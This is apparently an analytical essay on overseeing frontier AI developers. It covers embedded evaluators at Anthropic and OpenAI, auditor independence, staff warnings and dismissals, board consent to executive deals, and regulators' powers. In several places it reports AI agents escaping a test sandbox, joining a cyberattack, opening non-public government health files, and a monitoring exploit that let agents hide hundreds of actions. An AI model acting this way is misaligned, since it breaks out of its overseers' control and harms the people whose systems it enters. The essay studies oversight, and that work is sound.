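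In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began with METR in October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. OpenAI had already let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, test its internal monitoring system that summer.

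The comparison below draws on four accounts: two Reuters articles, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*; thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's terms; and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

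| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with METR and Redwood (summer pilot) | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company hardware, office space and internal systems | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with code, documents and some staff | Six people with selected models, data and staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | No known public list | Whatever OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property |
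| Redactions | Narrow ones, which METR may question in public | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose it | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports, with limits on what staff said |
| End | No published date | After three weeks | After four months |

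Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator in almost every row of the table. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic's terms for others are less generous. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

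The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal, because architecture affects whether a model writes out its reasoning in readable words, and many researchers depend on that reasoning to detect bad behaviour. If a new Claude model wrote down much less of its thinking, METR would probably notice from the transcripts, but it might not be able to find out why or to warn anyone before the model was built.

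OpenAI's November agreement with METR is narrower than Anthropic's. It covers one training run, the company's largest so far in reinforcement learning (training by reward), though METR may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Of the other two organisations, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for about six weeks, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of its findings. Thezvi points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of the evaluators Amodei described.

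OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It has also said its commitment to outside evaluators stands. Later phases may go further, but the November terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition lets OpenAI delay the publication of awkward facts, but it is more defensible than it looks because it also keeps Apollo from reporting office gossip as a finding. Ilya Sutskever's largely second-hand memo about Altman showed that this is a real danger. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

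Limited time constrains overseers as much as limited access. METR and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and understand more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, and Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even so, they established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They also stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. The terms of the monitoring pilot ruled out such a reassurance.

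The companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators move between jobs and could take a valuable design to a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* include a notice that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

That argument supports keeping secrets out of a published report, but not keeping them from the company's own directors, who owe the company confidentiality and may already see whatever the evaluators saw. None of the published terms mentions a copy for the board. OpenAI received the full 61-page report on its monitoring system, which described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. It is unknown whether the SSC also received it. A clause requiring every unredacted report to go to the SSC on the day the executives get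 it would reveal no secrets outside the company, and would help the committee more than publishing a few extra paragraphs would.

All these arrangements also depend on the developer's continued goodwill. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. He is right about METR's legal position. Anthropic's public promise gives METR some protection, because throwing it out would be embarrassing, but a developer could more quietly let an agreement expire or offer a smaller scope next time. A board could reduce this danger by contracting with the evaluator itself, so that only the directors could end the agreement.

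### Auditors whom the audited company doesn't choose

The best evidence on what happens when companies pick their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

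Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. So out of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate figures.

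The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show which of them produced the results. Central payment probably matters least for AI. METR's *Featured Research* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers provide it with access and free use of their models. METR could lose that access by offending a developer. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, this may be a worse threat than losing a fee, and no central fund can remove it. Someone other than the executives would have to decide which evaluators get access. Inside a single company, that could be the safety committee.

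Random assignment achieves nothing if there is only one suitable auditor. Leicht, who wants the government to secure evaluators' access, thinks METR is the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator and that others have narrower abilities. Random assignment could become useful in a few years if the field grows. METR recently raised about $71 million, which suggests that donors want that growth.

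Repeating measurements seems the most promising part to copy. A developer's board could pay a second evaluator to redo a random tenth of the first one's tests, without telling the first which tenth, so that careless work might be caught. This would work less well than it did in Gujarat, where engineers were measuring a physical quantity, the particles emitted by a chimney. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model was trying to hide something, but they should agree on simpler matters, such as how many alerts a monitoring system missed.

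Assignment by lot would also leave social ties in place. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Leicht sees an advantage in them, because a company's safety team will talk to people it knows but would stop talking in a chat channel if government agents joined. He accepts that familiarity can lead to capture, and thinks the danger is greatest while developers decide whether to admit evaluators. He seems right about both the advantage and the danger, which is a reason to rotate evaluators every year or two rather than look for ones with no ties to the industry.

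### Warnings from staff

Auditors and evaluators mostly find what they set out to look for, but an employee may see something that nobody thought to check. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents went rogue in the summer of 2026. They warned that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives ignored them, according to the article. A summary printed with it gives release deadlines as the reason and includes OpenAI's reply that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

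These employees did what most companies ask of their staff, and the warning went to the people whose deadlines it threatened. No known public record shows whether it reached the SSC. If it had, the committee could have asked for better monitoring months before the attack. The executives may have had sound reasons to think the existing monitoring was good enough, but a committee with power over safety should have been able to hear those reasons and decide.

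A channel to directors is useless if people are afraid to use it, and even a small increase in fear can make directors much less likely to hear of a problem. Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the 2012 simulator test that went so badly. Suppose each of four such people has a 20% chance of reporting what he knows, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 59%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the overseer hears falls to 19%.

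### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had begun looking for a source after The Information reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

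OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It said Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the research leader strongly agreed with what the three had recommended about working with outsiders.

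The researchers deny sharing any confidential information and call the stated reasons a pretext. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the investigation into Hugging Face, and says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him, which asked developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to that inbox, and reported the mistake at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

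Outsiders can't determine which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the disappearing messages are presumably gone. Both accounts may also be partly true, since someone can break a rule about messaging apps while helping an investigation the public badly needed.

The METR report was the most detailed independent public account of what OpenAI's agents had done, and Korbak says that some of his contact with Greenblatt was over Signal. An unsanctioned channel may therefore have helped overseers learn more. But someone could also have used the same channel to send a secret design to a competitor, and an auditor who found an empty chat history couldn't tell which had happened.

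The three researchers' contacts don't meet the definition of bypass on either account. They didn't commit OpenAI to anything. If one of the researchers did leak a design, nobody could reverse the leak, but protecting trade secrets is normally the executives' job, so he would have gone around management, not the board.

Balesni had also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive before he lost his job, so he had access to a director but lacked protection. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. That fear could also weaken the embedded evaluators, because much of what they learn depends on what staff are willing to tell them, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

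### What protected access would require

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. If a company names the evaluators, the approved tools and the subjects that are off limits, an honest employee knows what is safe to say, and the company can prove a breach. Messages between staff and auditors should stay on a system where the auditors can read them and neither the employee nor the executives can delete them.

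Staff also need a route to the safety committee that doesn't pass through the executives. The head of internal audit could run it, since a handful of directors can't read every complaint from a company of thousands, and would have to pass on anything serious within a few days. For a year after someone uses the route, the company could need the committee's consent to dismiss them and would have to give its reasons in writing. The same reasoning supports protecting committee members from removal, and employees need the protection more because they are much easier to replace. (The law gives some whistleblowers rights of their own, but a company can adopt a rule like this without waiting for legislators.)

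Such a rule would have drawbacks. An employee who expects to lose his job for poor work could file a complaint to keep it for another year. Executives who suspect a leak also can't leave the suspect with access to the company's designs while directors arrange a meeting. They could suspend his access immediately and keep paying him, and the committee could decide within a week or two. OpenAI would probably have lost little by showing the SSC its evidence against the three researchers first if that evidence was good, and if it was weak, the committee would have found out while all three still worked there.

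## Making outside commitments depend on the overseer's consent

If a chief executive signs a deal that the board has forbidden, the directors can dismiss him, but the other party may still be able to hold the company to the contract.

### When a forbidden signature still counts

The legal doctrine here is apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of American case law, sets two conditions for it. The outsider must reasonably believe that the person signing has authority, and that belief must come from something the company itself said or did. Making someone chief executive is usually enough for ordinary business. Under a related rule in Singapore, a board that appoints a chief executive impliedly authorises whatever falls within the usual scope of the job, according to Singapore Law Watch.

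A private instruction to an executive doesn't end his apparent authority. If he ignores it, he breaches a duty to the company, which can sue him, but an outsider who never heard of the instruction can still enforce the deal. This seems fair to the outsider, since the board chose the executive and was better placed than the outsider to control him.

The Indiana Supreme Court went even further in *Menard, Inc. v. Dage-MTI, Inc.* (2000). Arthur Sterling had been president of Dage, a small electronics company, for at least 20 years, mostly with little supervision. In 1993 the other directors told him that he could seek offers for 30 acres of the company's land but must not negotiate a sale, and that the board had to approve any offer. That December, without telling the other directors, he negotiated with Menard, a chain of home improvement stores, for about a week and signed a contract to sell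 the land for $1.45 million. The contract stated that he had authority to sign. When the directors found out, they told him to get Dage out of the deal, but they didn't warn Menard until 29 March 1994 that they might contest it.

The court held that the contract bound Dage. Sterling had told Menard early on that he needed his "partners" to agree, but he later said he had the board's authority, and the court thought it reasonable for Menard to believe him. The court also counted years of slack supervision against Dage, because Sterling had bought land before without asking the board.

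Another court might have ruled for Dage, as the trial court and the court of appeals did. The supreme court relied on "inherent authority", which comes from the office itself, and the newer restatement doesn't use that concept. But a board would be unwise to count on a favorable ruling. It should make sure the outsider hears about the limit from someone other than the executive it restricts.

The law reserves some decisions for the board, even if an outsider believes an officer can make them. In *Grimes v. Alteon, Inc.* (2002), a drug company's chief executive had allegedly promised an investor 10% of its next private stock sale. The Delaware Supreme Court held the promise unenforceable because the state's statutes require the board's written approval for commitments to issue stock. American courts also tend to limit an officer's authority to ordinary business, so a chief executive normally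 can't sell the whole company alone. But giving a customer access to a model is ordinary business for an AI developer, and a court might see giving a government early access the same way.

### Five tools and one agreement

Suppose a chief executive starts talking to a foreign minister on 1 March about giving the country's cyber-defence agency a model two months before its release. They settle the terms on 10 March and sign on 12 March, and the agency's engineers get access on 20 March. One clause lets the agency keep a copy of the model on its own servers. The directors would have refused that clause, but they don't meet until 30 March.

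The company could have used any of these five tools, listed from weakest to strongest. The dates assume that the board's safety committee receives the final terms on 10 March, can vote within a week, and approves the deal.

| Tool | Requirement | Access begins | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact log | A record of each talk within two days | 20 March | None |
| Notice with a waiting period | 14 days between final terms and signature | 1 April | 12 days |
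| Reserved matter | A committee vote before signature | 25 March | 5 days |
| Second signature | The vote, then a day to check the text | 26 March | 6 days |
| Contract conditional on approval | A vote before the contract takes effect | 20 March | None |

The contact log would show the first conversation by 3 March, nine days before the deal is signed. A director who read it could ask for the draft and object to the clause about servers. The log can't stop the deal, and it is useless if nobody reads it or the chief executive doesn't record the conversation.

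With a waiting period, directors have until 24 March to call a meeting and tell the chief executive to change the clause. If they are too busy to object, the deal goes ahead. California's attorney general has a right of this kind over some of the OpenAI Foundation's decisions. Anthropic's trust has a right to notice but no published waiting period.

If the agreement is a reserved matter, the chief executive may not sign until the committee approves, so the committee's silence blocks the agreement instead of allowing it. This would stop an honest chief executive on 12 March. If a dishonest one signed anyway, the agency could probably enforce the contract, as Menard did, unless it knew about the rule. The company should therefore send outsiders its list of reserved matters when talks begin and ask them to acknowledge it. Publishing the list online is less safe because the agency could say it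 never saw it.

A legislature could make the limit much harder to ignore by writing it into law, as Delaware did for stock. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training new models, in a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. No such law covers a private developer's deals with foreign governments.

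A second signature makes the board's consent visible. If the company's contracts have two signature lines, the agency's lawyers will notice if one is blank. The second signatory should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as the chair of the safety committee. Before signing, that person should compare the final text with the version the committee approved.

California law shows how a rule requiring two signatures can fail. Under section 313 of the California Corporations Code, a contract signed by one officer from each of two groups generally binds the company even if the officers lacked authority, unless the other party actually knew they lacked it. The first group includes the president, and the second includes the chief financial officer and the secretary. In *Snukal v. Flightways Manufacturing, Inc.* (2000), a man who held all three jobs leased a house in Malibu in the company's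 name and lived there himself. The California Supreme Court held that his signature alone bound the company, although its directors said they had never authorised the lease. According to JD Supra, the section doesn't apply to companies formed outside California, which excludes OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic, both Delaware corporations. But a two-signature rule has the same weakness at any company that lets one person fill both roles.

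The strongest tool is a clause stating that the contract has no effect until the board's secretary sends the agency proof of approval. The chief executive can still sign on 12 March, and the engineers can prepare while the committee considers the terms. If the committee approves them by the 17th, access begins on time. If it rejects the clause about servers, the company has no contract to cancel, and the agency can't claim to have been misled. This tool causes no delay in this example, although it is much stronger than the waiting period, which causes a 12-day delay.

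The condition has to apply from the first conversation. Weil's *Your Word May Really Be Your Bond* explains that under Delaware law an agreement can bind the parties before they sign the formal document, unless they have clearly agreed otherwise. The article describes a court enforcing an oral agreement that gave an investor, Sarissa, representation on Innoviva's board. The chief executive and the minister should therefore begin by exchanging a short note stating that nothing binds the company without the board's approval.

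The company's engineers also shouldn't issue credentials until the secretary confirms the vote. If the agency has already copied the model, a court can declare the contract void but can't ensure that every copy is deleted. The minister's public announcement should wait for the vote too.

### Contacts that need no consent

Most conversations with outsiders commit the company to nothing, so they don't need a vote. The American armed forces have a rule for such contacts that requires only notice. Section 151(f) of title 10, in the United States Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023) chapter, lets a member of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officers, make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department "after first informing the Secretary of Defense". The officer doesn't need the secretary's permission or have to wait, and the secretary can tell Congress if he disagrees.

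A developer could apply the Joint Chiefs' rule to its head of research. She could tell the board's secretary on Monday that she will brief a minister on Tuesday about what the next model can do, and then give the minister her own view. She could recommend early access but couldn't promise it. The rule works for the Joint Chiefs partly because a recommendation leaves the decision with Congress.

As a model, it has some gaps. An officer could inform the secretary only a minute beforehand, and subsection (f) doesn't specify how much he must disclose. A developer could require a day's notice and a list of topics, with an exception for unexpected calls from ministers.

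Under the same section, if another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissenting opinion to the chairman, the chairman must present it to the president or the defence secretary along with his own advice. Roy Woodruff's written doubts about the X-ray laser never reached the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. Under a similar rule, Nitze would have received them with Edward Teller's letter. Such a rule would also suit a chief executive's safety briefing, since colleagues may disagree about whether a model is ready.

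### What Delaware law does about executives who hide things

Delaware law also requires executives to tell directors important facts about a deal, even if the company has none of the five tools. In 1988 the investment firm KKR and Robert Maxwell's company were bidding for the publisher Macmillan. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, told KKR about Maxwell's bid without the board's knowledge. The board then gave KKR an option to buy some of Macmillan's assets, which in effect ended the auction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Macmillan Suitor Gets 2nd Try*, KKR had offered $90.05 a share and Maxwell $90.25.

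In *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down KKR's option even though the directors had approved it. A board's approval may therefore not save a deal if facts were hidden from the board. But KKR had itself received the tip, so a foreign agency that knew nothing of a chief executive's deception would have a better claim to keep its contract.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020) concerned a conflict of interest. John Haley, chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with Willis, an insurance broker. In September 2015 ValueAct, a large Willis shareholder, showed him a pay proposal for running the merged company. It allegedly offered more than $140 million over three years, compared with about $24 million at Towers. Haley then renegotiated the merger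 terms without telling his board about the proposal. The head of the board's pay committee later testified that he would have wanted to know about the pay talks.

A lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim, reasoning that the directors already knew Haley would run a bigger company and earn more. The supreme court reversed that decision and let the case go on, but it didn't find Haley liable. Pillsbury, a law firm, advises companies to ask people about their conflicts instead of relying on them to volunteer the information. Before voting on the minister's deal, the committee could ask the chief executive whether anyone connected with that government had offered him an investment, a job or anything else of value.

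Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. Delaware's Court of Chancery described this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to try. The judge thought a claim for such a failure might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

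Boeing's shareholders got past the first stage in 2021. They alleged that before the 737 MAX crashes no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and the board didn't regularly discuss it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In January 2023 the same court held in *McDonald's* that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. Shareholders claimed that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment, but their case failed that March, partly because the directors had responded to the problem. On this reasoning, a head of research who learns that a partner has unlawfully received a model should report it upwards.

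Directors' duty to monitor mostly concerns breaches of the law and dangers central to a company's business. A lawful but foolish agreement with a foreign government probably wouldn't give anyone a claim. A contact log would help directors show they had tried to stay informed, but it could hurt them if it recorded an obvious danger they then ignored.

### Who can sue

When directors fail to monitor a company, any claim against them belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf only by showing in detail that at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. Many company charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder seeking damages from them has to show disloyalty or bad faith. Haley's shareholders could sue on their own behalf because they said they had personally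 received too little in the merger.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI's operating company or Anthropic, can sue over the directors' duty to weigh its public purpose only if they own enough stock. The minimum is 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's value of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough, but members of the public cannot sue under public benefit corporation law.

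Lawsuits can also take too long. The Towers merger closed in January 2016, and more than four years later the Delaware Supreme Court had decided only that the case could continue. The same court ruled in the Macmillan case on the day it heard the argument, because a rival bidder wanted the company and had strong reason to sue quickly. A secret agreement on early model access may have no losing bidder to challenge it. A duty to tell the board therefore works much better alongside a contract that takes effect only once the board approves it.

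### Emergencies, leaks, habit and secrecy

Suppose the minister calls at midnight because hackers are attacking hospitals, and the new model could help that night. The request can't wait a week. The board could let the chief executive grant emergency access for 72 hours, provided that he tells the committee's chair immediately. The model would stay on the company's own servers, and he could not use this power to hand over a copy. Access would end after 72 hours unless the committee extended it.

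Notice can reach people quickly if someone has planned for it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior American officials. In its first year, delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC only delivered information, and a committee also needs time to think and vote. This is a good reason to keep emergency powers temporary instead of expecting directors to approve a complicated contract in an hour.

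Executives may also fear that directors will leak. If each of ten directors has a 2% chance of leaking a deal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With a committee of three, it is about 6%. This supports sending sensitive deals to a small committee, but not leaving them to one executive, who can also leak. In the Macmillan auction, the harmful leak came from the chief executive.

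Approval by habit is a more serious problem, and Macmillan's board is a severe example. Before the auction, managers had proposed a restructuring that would give them control of part of the company. The directors set up a special committee to review it independently, but Evans chose its members, and one of the five never attended a meeting. The committee's financial adviser, Lazard, had already spent more than 500 hours working on the plan with management. Evans and his colleagues didn't tell the committee the extent of this work.

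None of the five tools would have helped a board like that, because each works only if somebody uses it. Directors should choose their own advisers before the executives have spoken to them. The list of reserved matters should be short, so that members have time to read the contracts.

Classified contracts are the hardest case. A director without a security clearance can't read the classified terms, and if the government that grants clearances is also the customer, it has some influence over who reviews its own contract. The board could put at least two directors with clearances on the committee. The full board could also approve unclassified limits beforehand, covering which models the customer may use, whose servers they run on and who can switch them off. A lawyer with a clearance who reports to the board would then certify that the contract stays within those limits.

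The other directors would still rely on that lawyer's word, which only another person with a clearance could check. This may be harder with a foreign government, because its secrecy rules might bar all of the company's directors from reading the terms. The company could insist on keeping the main terms unclassified, and refuse the deal if the government won't let anyone who answers to the board read the rest.

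## What public authorities can see, compel and stop

Requiring the board's consent to a contract protects the public only if the directors refuse dangerous contracts. If they approve one, or nobody tells them about it, the remaining safeguard is a public authority, which may have the power to see what a developer is doing, compel it to answer questions, or stop it. In late 2026, most authorities that oversaw frontier AI relied mainly on information the companies gave them, and American ones generally needed a court order to stop anything.

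### Which authority can do what

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It can't demand a model, question an executive or delay a release.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according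 to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. It therefore helps the government see a model early, but does not help it compel answers or stop a release.

The order didn't make CAISI responsible for deciding early access, so a chief executive who settles it with the NSA's director while CAISI is still testing the model hasn't bypassed CAISI.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared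 with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. But the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and it mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. The Commission therefore has much less power over a Pentagon contract or an unreleased model in a Californian test environment.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation from which OpenAI's agents escaped, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI didn't bypass the emergency office by not reporting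 it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but that his work isn't done.

SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for violating its own published safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on evaluations and covers models that only its own staff use. Under the new framework, which largely covers models for outside users, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The state would base any fines on the new framework. A law that specified the minimum content of a framework would remove most of this problem.

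New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, but it doesn't let officials veto releases.

Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) lists two other Californian measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, alongside the children's safety laws that Governor Newsom signed. SB 813 began as a plan to have the state approve private organisations that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 as a plan to create a public register of AI auditors. Such laws could make outside audits more trustworthy, but voluntary certification can't stop a company from releasing a model. In Congress, House members were considering a bipartisan proposal in July to require incident reports and audits, with strict penalties, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

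| Law or office | What officials can see | Can they compel answers? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models that developers submit | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and models | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports of the gravest incidents | Partly, through fines | No |
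| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Partly, through fines | No |
| State consumer-protection and nuisance law | Whatever a subpoena or lawsuit produces | Yes, with a court's help | Only through a court order |

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also get information about OpenAI through a memorandum that the company signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). The memorandum requires senior executives to be available to meet his office every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of a committee of the Foundation's board to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings and publish a report on its mission at least once a year.

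OpenAI must promptly send Bonta the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its right to approve the company's actions on safety, and notify him before any material change to the committee's authority. He may therefore already know which decisions need the committee's approval, a question outsiders have been asking OpenAI to answer.

The memorandum has no clause on reporting safety incidents. If an agent broke into another company's systems the day after a quarterly meeting, OpenAI could argue that the next meeting was soon enough to report it. Bonta could object that nearly three months isn't "timely", but only if he already knew about the break-in.

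Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the intended beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her terms. OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant changes in its governance, though the list doesn't specify how many days. The SSC's chair must receive everything the operating company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. This gives the committee more information, but the information doesn't go to Jennings.

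If Bonta thinks OpenAI has broken the memorandum, he has to take the matter to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his written consent.

Some of the terms have had an effect. The Foundation had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who didn't also sit on the operating company's board, and it had not done so by early September. Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to have met the requirement, because he is an observer on the company's board, not a director.

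It is harder to tell whether the attorneys general have used their own rights. No known public record shows that OpenAI has filed a 21-day notice or that Bonta has hired experts at the Foundation's expense. This may be because OpenAI hasn't tried to change its mission or leave California. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial. When Bonta went to court that November, the two claims that news reports describe were based on other laws.

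### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after finding out.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to tell a foreign government, but their deadlines are useful for comparison. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have been on time only if it had learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August. Under the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline, it would have been late whichever day in August it learned of the intrusion.

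A two-sentence warning from OpenAI would have let Australian officials save their server logs and look for other intrusions while the company investigated. OpenAI may have wanted to establish which files the agent had opened before it alarmed a government. That is a good reason to take care over the final report, but it doesn't justify saying nothing in the meantime. If nobody in Australia had noticed the agent, officials couldn't have demanded answers about it, however strong their legal powers.

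The developer dealt directly with a government and chose the date. It is unknown whether the SSC heard before the Australians did or was asked how long to wait.

### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of the month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has ruled on his allegations.

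IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

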